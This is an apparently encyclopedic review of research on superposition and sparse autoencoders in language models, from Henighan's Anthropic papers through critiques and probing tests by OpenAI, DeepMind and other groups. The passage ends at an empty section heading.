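# The debate over superposition and sparse autoencoders after Tom Henighan's papers

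## What Henighan's papers proposed, 2022 to 2024

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained neural network works by breaking it into parts a person can understand. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers turns each token into a list of numbers called an activation. Researchers treat an activation as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number.

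The natural parts to look at are the neurons, each of which supplies one number in an activation. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, so a researcher learns very little from knowing that such a neuron is active. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

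Tom Henighan, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, co-authored four papers between 2022 and 2024 that proposed an explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to many concepts, and a tool for separating those concepts. The explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions, so each neuron helps represent many concepts. The tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to separate them. Other laboratories took up both ideas, and both are now in dispute. Henighan's role differed from paper to paper.

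### Five features in two dimensions

Before 2022, researchers had proposed superposition in early work on embeddings, the vectors a network uses to represent words and other inputs, and others had begun to use it to explain polysemantic neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out to show that superposition can actually happen. Henighan was fifth of the paper's sixteen authors.

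Much of the argument depends on what "feature" means. Roughly, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of activations. Elhage and colleagues found it hard to be more exact. Counting any function of the input would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat", while counting only concepts that people understand would exclude anything a network had discovered and people had not. They settled on defining a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and conceded that this is slightly circular. The definition is also hard to apply, since the larger network usually does not exist.

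A space with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Superposition means using these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than there are dimensions. Because the directions overlap slightly, one active feature can look like slight activity in another, an error called interference.

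To study the trade, Elhage and colleagues built a network small enough to understand completely. Its input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. A matrix W squeezes the list down to m numbers, fewer than n, and the transpose of the same matrix expands it again:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction representing one feature. The bias b is a constant for each output, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to make the output x′ match the input x, with the squared error on each feature weighted by an importance that the researchers assign.

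Without the ReLU, the network is purely linear, and superposition never reduces its total error. Once the dimensions run out, storing one more feature reduces the error on that feature, but the overlap always adds at least as much error elsewhere. The best such a network can do is keep the m most important features and drop the rest. The ReLU makes superposition useful because it sets negative interference to zero, so that interference adds no error. A negative bias helps remove small positive interference too, by pushing it below zero before the ReLU is applied.

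An idealised example, with hand-picked rather than trained weights, shows how this works. Five features each have a vector of length 1 in two dimensions, and the vectors are 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a regular pentagon. The overlap between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for vectors two steps apart. Every bias is −0.309.

When one feature is on at full strength, its own output is 1 − 0.309, or about 0.69. The outputs for its two neighbours are 0.309 − 0.309, which is zero, and the other two are negative, so the ReLU sets them to zero. The model therefore recovers the right feature, somewhat weakened, with no false signals from the others.

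When two adjacent features are active, each raises the other, and both are recovered at 1. If the two are not adjacent, each comes to 1 − 0.809 − 0.309, which is below zero, so both are output as zero. The feature between them, which was absent from the input, receives 0.309 from each side and appears at 0.31 after the same 0.309 is subtracted.

Whether superposition is useful therefore depends on how often features are active together, which happens less when inputs are sparse. If each of the five features is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together in about 2.3% of inputs. If each were active half the time, that would rise to 81%, and the pentagon would be a very bad way to store them.

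Training produces much the same solution. When Elhage and colleagues trained the network on five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, the vectors formed a regular pentagon, with lengths adjusted to offset what the bias subtracts. When the features differed in importance, the result depended on sparsity. If every feature was always active, the network represented the two most important at right angles and left out the others. At 80% sparsity it represented four features as two pairs of opposites, and at 90% it represented all five as a pentagon. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results. In a comment on the paper, Henighan and his co-author Chris Olah added that the geometric patterns often look cleaner when more features have to share the same space.

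Superposition can hold fewer features than the exponential number of nearly orthogonal directions suggests. Elhage and colleagues use compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, to argue that at a given sparsity the number of features can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. The ratio of features to dimensions rises as features get rarer.

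There is little doubt that superposition occurs in at least some networks. But the toy model cannot show whether language models work this way, because its designers chose the features in advance and made them sparse. The paper calls it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

In the follow-up, *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the same toy model on limited data. They found that it stores individual examples in superposition when there are few of them, and stores the features when there are many. Between these two regimes, adding data first worsened the model's performance on new inputs, then improved it.

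### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few directions from a large set, one can try to recover that set. Anthropic also tried the alternative of training networks without superposition. Bricken and colleagues report that this failed because neurons could still be polysemantic even when they forced a network to use one neuron at a time, which rules out superposition.

"Towards Monosemanticity" explains with an example how training can produce polysemantic neurons without superposition. The example has a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction error (cross-entropy) is about 0.8. If it fires for two, the error is about 0.7, so training favours a neuron that responds to two features. Polysemantic neurons alone are therefore not proof of superposition.

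The remaining approach was to search for directions in networks as they are. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this with a dictionary that usually has many more entries than there are dimensions. Anthropic calls these entries "features" in its papers. "Latents" is more neutral, because the later dispute is about whether the SAE's entries match features of the model.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use an SAE with two steps. The encoder decides how strongly each latent i fires for an activation x:

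fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a learned vector that picks up the latent's pattern, and cᵢ is a learned threshold. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction dᵢ for each latent, in proportion to how strongly it fires, plus a constant b:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training minimises the average, over many tokens, of this loss:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with each latent that fires and so pushes the SAE to use only a few. The penalty includes ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the latent's direction, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to match. The number λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy, and nobody knows its correct value.

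This loss does not measure meaning or what the language model later does with the activation. If the latents turn out to be intelligible, or to steer the model's output in sensible ways, that counts as evidence because the training did not optimize for either result.

### The one-layer test of 2023

Henighan took over the project behind *Towards Monosemanticity* from Tristan Hume and led it, and he is second to last in the paper's author list. The team studied about the simplest language model it could not already explain, a one-layer transformer (the standard architecture for language models) with 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of the model's activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. Most of the analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 latents, 168 of which were dead, meaning they never fired on 100 million examples.

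One latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires, and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. No neuron does anything similar. However, only a quarter of the tokens on which the latent fires most weakly are Arabic, and Bricken and colleagues suspect that some latents may point in slightly the wrong direction.

"Towards Monosemanticity" used that example because it was easy to check. To judge typical latents, Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, scored latents and neurons without knowing which was which. Scores went up to 14, depending on how confident and specific his explanation was and how well it fitted both the text that activated the unit and the unit's effect on the model's predictions. He scored 412 samples from 162 latents and neurons, drawn from weak as well as strong responses. The median was 12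 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he could not form a hypothesis. The exact medians are uncertain because the only rater was also an author, but his personal judgment is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

Latents also did better than neurons on an automated test, though by a smaller margin. Anthropic's model Claude wrote a description of each unit, then used it to guess which tokens the unit makes more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

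The team ran two further checks on whether the latents belong to the model or merely reflect the text. When they shuffled the transformer's weights and trained an SAE on the result, many of the latents responded to single tokens, and most of the others made no sense. They also trained a second transformer from a different random start. The typical latent had a fairly close counterpart there, with a median correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Both results suggest that the SAE picks up something the transformer learned, but they do not establish that each latent is one of the transformer's basic units. The team said they were agnostic about whether features are fundamental or just a convenient description.

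The team also measured how much of the layer the dictionary captures by replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. The model kept 79% of the layer's benefit, and 94.5% with the largest dictionary.

Larger dictionaries also divided some features into several more specific ones, which Bricken and colleagues called feature splitting. The smallest dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits. The dictionary of 4,096 latents had three. One responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to strings that encode ordinary text. The next size up had many more. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an ideal set of features exists and that small dictionaries give a coarse summary of it, but they allowed that there may be no correct number of features.

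### Claude 3 Sonnet

A one-layer model is far smaller than a commercial one, and the worry was that the method would not scale. *Scaling Monosemanticity* addressed this by applying the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. Anthropic published the paper in May 2024, and it reached the preprint server arXiv in May 2026. Henighan led this project too and is the paper's last and corresponding author. The team trained SAEs of three sizes on activations from the middle of the model's residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

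| Latents in the dictionary | Dead latents | Live latents, roughly | Latents for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents fired on the average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. A latent counts as dead if it never fired over a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest dictionary has eight times as many latents as the middle one but only about four times as many live ones. Other laboratories later reduced the share of dead latents by changing the training.

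Many of the latents were far more abstract than any in the one-layer model. One fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. Another fires on computer functions that add numbers, including those that do so only by calling another function.

Templeton and colleagues tested whether the latents affect the model's behavior by steering the model with them. They split each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the remaining error, set one latent to a chosen value in the reconstruction, added the error back unchanged, and ran the rest of the model. In one test, they set the addition latent to five times its highest observed value and asked the model for the output of a short program that multiplies 1 by 2. The model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs. This is good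 evidence that the latent's direction has the effect its label suggests, but weaker evidence about how the model normally works, since they found that interesting results typically required values outside the range the latent reaches by itself.

They also briefly compared the SAE with a simpler method. Using the same handful of examples that had led them to a latent, they computed a direction by subtracting the model's average activation on counterexamples from its average on examples. They could not interpret these directions, and in most cases could not steer the model with them. The SAE did better, but the comparison covered only a few case studies with very little data, and the paper leaves open whether the advantage matters in practice.

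Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough on request, but the largest dictionary in "Scaling Monosemanticity" had latents for only about 60% of them. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. The paper estimated that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary of about a billion live latents to get its own. It called it quite likely that the dictionaries were orders of magnitude short of all the features, and that finding the rest with existing methods would take much more computing power than training the model had.

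Templeton and colleagues also listed more fundamental limitations. They had no ground truth for judging a dictionary, only a loss that served as a proxy for interpretability. The sparsity penalty makes latents fire more weakly than they should, which the team believed did significant harm. Some features may be spread over several layers, and an SAE trained at one point in the network cannot fully capture them. The team could show that when a latent fires strongly, its concept is usually present, but had much more trouble measuring whether the latent fires whenever the concept is present. They had found latents related to deception, bias and biological weapons, but wrote that nothing in the paper showed any of them to be useful for safety. They were "pretty persuaded" that features and superposition were useful in practice, but added that the theory "still isn't that tested".

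## OpenAI and DeepMind scale the method, and critics test its features

"Scaling Monosemanticity" left two practical problems unsolved: most of the latents in its largest dictionary were dead, and the sparsity penalty weakened the activations of the rest. OpenAI published fixes for both a month later, and Google DeepMind developed its own for the second. These fixes made SAEs more accurate. From September 2024, a series of papers tested a separate question, whether the latents were the model's own features.

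### OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues removed the sparsity penalty, leaving reconstruction error as the only loss. Their encoder computes a score for every latent, then applies a rule called TopK, which keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. Researchers can therefore choose the number of active latents directly instead of adjusting the penalty weight λ by trial and error. TopK also prevents shrinkage, in which the penalty weakens latents. But it gives every token exactly k latents, regardless of how much there is to represent.

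Dead latents are hard to revive because a latent that never fires gets no training signal. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in OpenAI's tests. Gao and colleagues started each latent with the same direction in the encoder and the decoder, and added a small extra loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error the live ones leave. In their largest SAE, only 7% of latents were dead. Anthropic had earlier proposed a different extra loss, "ghost grads". Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that ghost grads worked less well than resetting dead latents until they scaled the loss by the share of latents that were dead.

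OpenAI's largest SAE had 16 million latents and trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. To predict how error falls with size, Gao and colleagues fitted scaling laws, equations that relate performance to resources. They drew on two earlier papers that Henighan had co-written, one for a way to measure SAE error against computing power and the other for a constant term, the error that scale never removes. For n latents, of which k are active, their fit for GPT-4 is:

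L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

L is the reconstruction error as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average activation. Only the first term depends on the size of the dictionary. At k = 32, doubling the dictionary cuts that term by about 11%, while the second term stays at about 0.20. If the fit holds at larger sizes, no dictionary with 32 active latents will explain more than about 80% of the variance. Gao and colleagues suggest the remainder may be noise or some other kind of structure.

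When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's real activations with the SAE's reconstructions, it predicted about as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power. Bricken and colleagues had used a scale that gives higher scores, on which deleting the activations scores zero and leaving them intact scores 100%. OpenAI's SAE scores 98.2% on that scale. Gao and colleagues distrust the higher number because deleting the activations in this part of the network does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. They also conceded that many of the latents' responses, especially in GPT-4, were "not yet adequately monosemantic".

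### DeepMind's repairs and Gemma Scope

Scaling SAEs to larger models was then one of the Google DeepMind team's two main goals. The team's first fix changed where the sparsity penalty applied. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues split the encoder into a part that determines whether a latent is active and a part that estimates how strongly. They applied the penalty only to the first part, so it no longer shrank the estimated strengths. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as ordinary SAEs for similar accuracy. In a blinded comparison, DeepMind researchers found the two kinds of latent about equally easy to interpret.

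JumpReLU achieves the same goal more simply. An ordinary SAE subtracts its threshold from each score, so with a threshold of 1, a score of 3 becomes 2. JumpReLU sets scores below the threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged, so 3 stays 3. Its penalty depends on how many latents are active, regardless of their strength. Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed that a Gated SAE whose two parts share weights is mathematically equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE. Unlike TopK, JumpReLU lets the number of active latents vary from token to token.

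In August 2024 DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models. For the 2-billion-parameter model, it includes dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for the residual stream throughout the network. The release let researchers elsewhere examine large dictionaries without paying to train them. Some of the sharpest criticism of SAEs came from researchers who used these dictionaries.

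### How a latent loses part of its concept

Feature splitting, which Bricken and colleagues had found with base64, is often harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a Gemma Scope dictionary with one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l. Anyone who wants to detect all words starting with L can use both. The paper also identifies a worse variant, feature absorption, in which a general latent appears to track a concept but misses some cases because more specific latents activate on those cases instead.

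The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" have directions s and h, each of length 1 and at right angles to each other, and that the activation for the word "short" is s + h. An SAE with one latent per direction activates both at strength 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. If its second latent had the combined direction s + h instead, that latent could reconstruct the activation equally well by itself. Because s + h has length √2, the penalty would fall to about 1.41λ. The "starts with S" latent would then have to stay off for "short", or the SAE would add s twice.

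This saving is possible because "short" always implies "starts with S". If h could occur without s, the combined latent would sometimes add s when it was absent. TopK does not remove the incentive either, because combining the two frees one of the k places for another latent.

Chanin and colleagues produced the effect in a toy model with four features. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, more general one, the latent for the general feature stopped firing wherever the specific feature was active.

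They then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B by having the model name the first letter of words. For reference, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on labelled activations. In one SAE, latent 6510 seemed to represent "starts with S" and fired on most such words, but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to forms of "short", fired instead. Its direction aligned with the probe only about a fifth as well as latent 6510's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of "starts with S". Switching it off affected the model's spelling of "short" far more than switching off any other latent. After they removed the part of its direction that matched the probe, switching it off had almost no effect.

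They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it requires the general latent to be completely inactive and a single other latent to dominate. Templeton and colleagues had left open whether latents fire every time their concept is present. Absorption gives a specific reason to think that many do not, which is a serious problem for anyone hoping to use a latent to detect deception.

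### Different sizes and different seeds

Bricken and colleagues had conjectured that an ideal set of features exists. If it does, a large enough SAE should be complete, missing none of these features, and its latents should be atomic, meaning they can't be broken into smaller ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested both properties on eight GPT-2 Small SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents and two SAEs from Gemma Scope.

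To test whether a smaller SAE was complete, they inserted latents from a larger one into it. They compared the latents' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. In GPT-2, latents with a similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, so they carried information that it lacked. Latents with closer matches tended to make the reconstruction worse, because the SAE then represented the same thing twice. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure".

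The test of whether latents are atomic used a "meta-SAE", an SAE trained on the latent directions of another SAE. With 2,304 entries, it reconstructed 49,152 directions using about four entries for each. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into pieces that included scientists, famous people, German, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the pieces, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for random guessing. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the evidence that latents are composites is weaker than the evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete.

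Leask and colleagues also attributed the composites to sparsity. Three colours and three shapes need only six latents, but an SAE with nine, one for each combination, can represent a blue square with one active latent instead of two. A larger dictionary has more room for such combinations. They concluded that no single dictionary size is correct and advised researchers to choose a size that suits the task.

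Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in the random seed that sets their starting weights. When they trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on one feedforward network inside the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. They found the same problem in three language models and several SAE designs. TopK SAEs were less stable than the older kind, even at equal sparsity, so OpenAI's method seems to have gained accuracy but lost some reproducibility.

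A figure like 30% depends on what counts as the same latent. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two latents can have identical directions and never fire together, or have perpendicular directions and always fire together, even when both SAEs reconstruct perfectly. Direction and firing also disagreed in toy experiments by Bal (2026). *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* matched 22 known features to latents by direction. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the matching latents never fired when their feature was present, and in a poor one, 17 never did.

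The unstable latents also seem to matter less than the stable ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that latents that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. The unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text, and each has little effect. A synthetic example suggests that they can arise when two SAEs find the same small subspace, such as a plane, but choose different directions within it. This instability does little harm to an SAE as a summary of the activations, but it is a good reason not to treat every latent as a unit of the model.

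### Known features and random baselines

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs against known features in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They built artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity, which nobody knows for a real model.

They compared TopK with three other designs: JumpReLU, Matryoshka (a nested design described below) and BatchTopK, which applies the TopK limit across a whole batch of tokens. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200, counting a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a match. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all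 four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones.

The very low recovery rates are therefore specific to particular designs. TopK's success in the easier setting also suggests that the information was available and the other designs failed to learn it. The experiment still shows that good reconstruction is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

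For real models, Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an SAE scores if part of it stays random. One baseline never changes its random decoder directions, and another never changes its random encoder. A third, the "soft-frozen" baseline, lets each decoder direction move only while its cosine similarity to its random starting point stays at 0.8 or more. Their headline comparisons were close:

| Test | Fully trained SAE | Random baseline |
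|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction: share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability: an AI model uses a latent's description to predict when it fires | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing: detecting a concept, such as sentiment, from very few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing: changing one fact about a subject but not others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Soft-frozen directions are less random than the name suggests, though. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn about 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with any feature at right angles to its starting point. Completely frozen decoder directions did clearly worse on two of the tests, explaining 58% of the variance and scoring 0.57 to 0.62 on editing, where trained SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74. But on sparse probing they matched the trained SAE at one sparsity setting, with both scoring 0.70 against 0.50 for guessing.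 Korznikov and colleagues argue that with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

The interpretability result bears most directly on Anthropic's case, because readable latents are weaker evidence for an SAE if nearly random directions are almost as readable. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Shi, Li and colleagues similarly point out that a network may not use a feature even if people can describe it well. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

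### Nested dictionaries and atomic features

Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced Matryoshka SAEs in 2025 to address absorption. The design nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and trains each to rebuild the activation on its own. A small inner dictionary has no room for a separate latent for the word "short", so its "starts with S" latent has to fire on that word. The design does not obviously solve the problems with seeds and random baselines. In Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test, it recovered no more features than JumpReLU or BatchTopK, but the features in that test were independent, so there was no absorption to prevent.

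In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) challenge the view that SAEs have no stable units to find. They assume that a model builds every activation from one fixed set of directions, using at most K at a time, and call the corresponding features atomic. They prove that if the inputs are varied enough, no other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer than K active entries. Any smaller dictionary needs at least 2K. They also prove that a dictionary too small to hold every atomic feature still recovers the most common ones if its sparsity is right and its error is close to the minimum.

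Many latents in a small SAE should therefore reappear in every larger one. To check, they trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in all five larger ones. Matching latents by when they fire, instead of by direction, gave 60% for one model and 66% for the other. SAEs trained on different data shared 26% to 59% of their directions. Principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions in data, never exceeded 15%.

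Splitting also reversed in some cases. Single latents got worse at detecting words beginning with "a" as the dictionary grew, then improved again at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents as the largest, which suggests that overly strict sparsity was the main cause. Their theory implies that Anthropic's sparsity penalty for Claude 3 Sonnet was too strong, and that the cluster of San Francisco latents around the Golden Gate Bridge mixes several atomic features.

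These results substantially answer Leask and colleagues by showing that much of a dictionary can persist when its size changes. They also suggest a way to avoid absorption, but the evidence on this conflicts. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption at 65,000 latents than at 16,000 and doubted that changing size or sparsity would fix it. Peng and colleagues expect large enough dictionaries with the right sparsity to recover both general and specific features, but they have not yet tested this on the residual streams that Chanin and colleagues studied.

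The theory's three predictions concern size, training data and hierarchy, so they largely don't explain the disagreement between seeds. In the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, the SAEs found the most common features first, which fits the theory. But they missed most of the rare features, even though they had a latent available for every feature. The proof applies to dictionaries whose error is close to the minimum, and ordinary training may not get that close.

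## DeepMind steps back in 2025, and Anthropic changes course

Most earlier tests measured whether latents are accurate, readable or stable. Those measurements cannot settle whether SAEs work, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare with the latents. In early 2025 several groups turned to testing whether an SAE can do a useful job better than a simpler tool, which doesn't require such a list.

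### SAEs against ordinary classifiers

One such job is probing a model's activations for some property. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) expected SAEs to help when training data is scarce or flawed. An ordinary linear probe gives a weight to each of the thousands of numbers in an activation, so it can easily fit chance patterns in a small dataset. A probe that uses only a few meaningful latents has fewer weights with which to fit them.

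They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. Most of the experiments used the language model Gemma 2 9B and its Gemma Scope SAEs. For each SAE probe, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a logistic regression on those alone. They compared the SAE probes with five standard methods that used the raw activations, including logistic regression (the usual linear probe), nearest neighbours and a small neural network.

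With enough SAE probes to choose from, one will beat the baselines by luck. So Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who tries every available method, picks the one that does best on a validation set, and uses it on new data. They ran the simulation with and without SAE probes among the options. When data was plentiful, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes made average performance on new data slightly worse. This can happen because the method that does best on the validation set is not always the best on new data.

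That result did not surprise them, so they made the conditions harder. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, varied the share of "yes" examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these settings. For eight datasets they also changed the test data, for example by switching the language or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression usually performed better than the SAE probe on these. On two of three such tasks, the SAE probe improved when they dropped latents that an AI model had ranked as less relevant, so some of the latents were probably picking up coincidental patterns in the training data.

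In a more encouraging test at Anthropic in 2024, Trenton Bricken and colleagues found that classifiers trained on SAE latents detected biology-related misuse slightly better than linear probes. The advantage came from taking each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt before training the classifier, so that a clue in the middle of the text counted as much as one at the end. Kantamneni and colleagues at first saw the same benefit, with pooling raising the share of datasets on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the share fell to 8.7% once the baseline could also use every token.

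Wu and colleagues found in AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, that SAEs were also worse than simpler methods at steering models. Farrell and colleagues had already reported in 2024 that fixing the values of relevant latents worked worse than existing methods for removing bioweapon knowledge from a model.

However, SAEs were attractive mainly because they might find concepts nobody had thought to label, whereas a probe needs labelled examples of a known concept. Kantamneni and colleagues also used one layer for every dataset and chose it because the baselines did best there, which may have slightly favoured the baselines.

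### DeepMind's search for harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published their own test of whether SAEs could detect harmful intent in users' requests to a chat model. Rajamanoharan had helped develop the Gated and JumpReLU SAEs. He and Neel Nanda, another member of the team, had also co-authored the probing study with Kantamneni, so the two results are not fully independent.

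The team trained probes on activations from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 harmful and harmless prompts. It then tested them on 3,850 "out-of-distribution" prompts from different sources. A prompt counted as harmful if the request was harmful, whether or not the model complied. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, which is text meant to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as those asking how many words a harmful request contained. The out-of-distribution set used jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data.

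Smith and colleagues expected ordinary probes to do well on familiar data and SAE probes to transfer better to unfamiliar data. But a dense linear probe, which uses the whole activation, was almost perfect on both, scoring 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

Single latents did much worse and could not fit the training data. About 20 latents together could classify prompts from the familiar sources, but they did distinctly worse than the dense probe out of distribution, where the team had expected them to do better.

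The Gemma Scope SAEs may have done worse because they had never been trained on the chat model's own replies, so Smith and colleagues fine-tuned them (trained them further) on real chat conversations. This closed about half the gap, and training new SAEs on chat data from scratch did no better. They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of the activation itself. With the Gemma Scope SAE before fine-tuning, the probe's score fell by only 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 out of distribution. The SAE was evidently discarding information that mattered for unfamiliar prompts.

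The dense probe was nearly perfect, so no other method, including SAEs, could have beaten it by a visible margin. But its score also shows that the activations contained the information in a form that a linear classifier could extract.

Why did the SAE probes miss it? Smith and colleagues considered several explanations:

- "Harmful intent" may not be a combination of a few basic concepts inside the model, so that even a perfect SAE would need many latents for it. That would be a fundamental problem for anyone who hopes SAEs will isolate such concepts. It could also mean that the category is fuzzy and depends on the values of whoever labels the data, but then it is surprising that a linear probe generalises so well.
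- The model may use a few basic concepts that these SAEs learned badly.
- Some of the relevant directions may be missing from the dictionary. Better training might fix this, as it might fix badly learned concepts.
- The dictionary may represent accidental patterns in the data just as well as relevant ones, which would leave a sparse probe no reason to prefer the relevant ones.

Their guess was that several of these were true at once.

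The SAEs did help the team find flaws in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to be a latent for question marks. The team checked the data and found that the harmful prompts were all instructions, while the harmless set included questions. It removed this and similar differences before the final tests. The cleaning also helped the linear probes, so the final scores understate the SAEs' contribution. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found comparable flaws without an SAE by reading the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe.

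Smith and colleagues also found a weakness in the usual way of scoring how readable an SAE is. The score weights all latents equally, but some latents fire on more than a tenth of all tokens and often make no sense. In the extreme case, an SAE could use a small group of unreadable latents for all the reconstruction, fill the rest of its dictionary with latents for specific pairs of tokens, and still score very well. They recommended weighting each latent by how often it fires.

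The team decided to deprioritise fundamental research on SAEs. It called its probing results disheartening but not enough to justify the change on their own. It made the change because other groups had also found negative results on probing, unlearning and steering, while clear successes against good baselines were few and mostly came from niche settings. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they outperform other methods. It speculated that the field had over-invested in them.

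The DeepMind team kept SAEs as a tool, especially for exploring puzzling behavior, and said it might return to SAE research if someone made progress on the core problems. It advised researchers still working on SAEs to study known faults, such as absorption, and to spend much less effort on improving reconstruction at a given sparsity.

### From reverse-engineering to useful tasks

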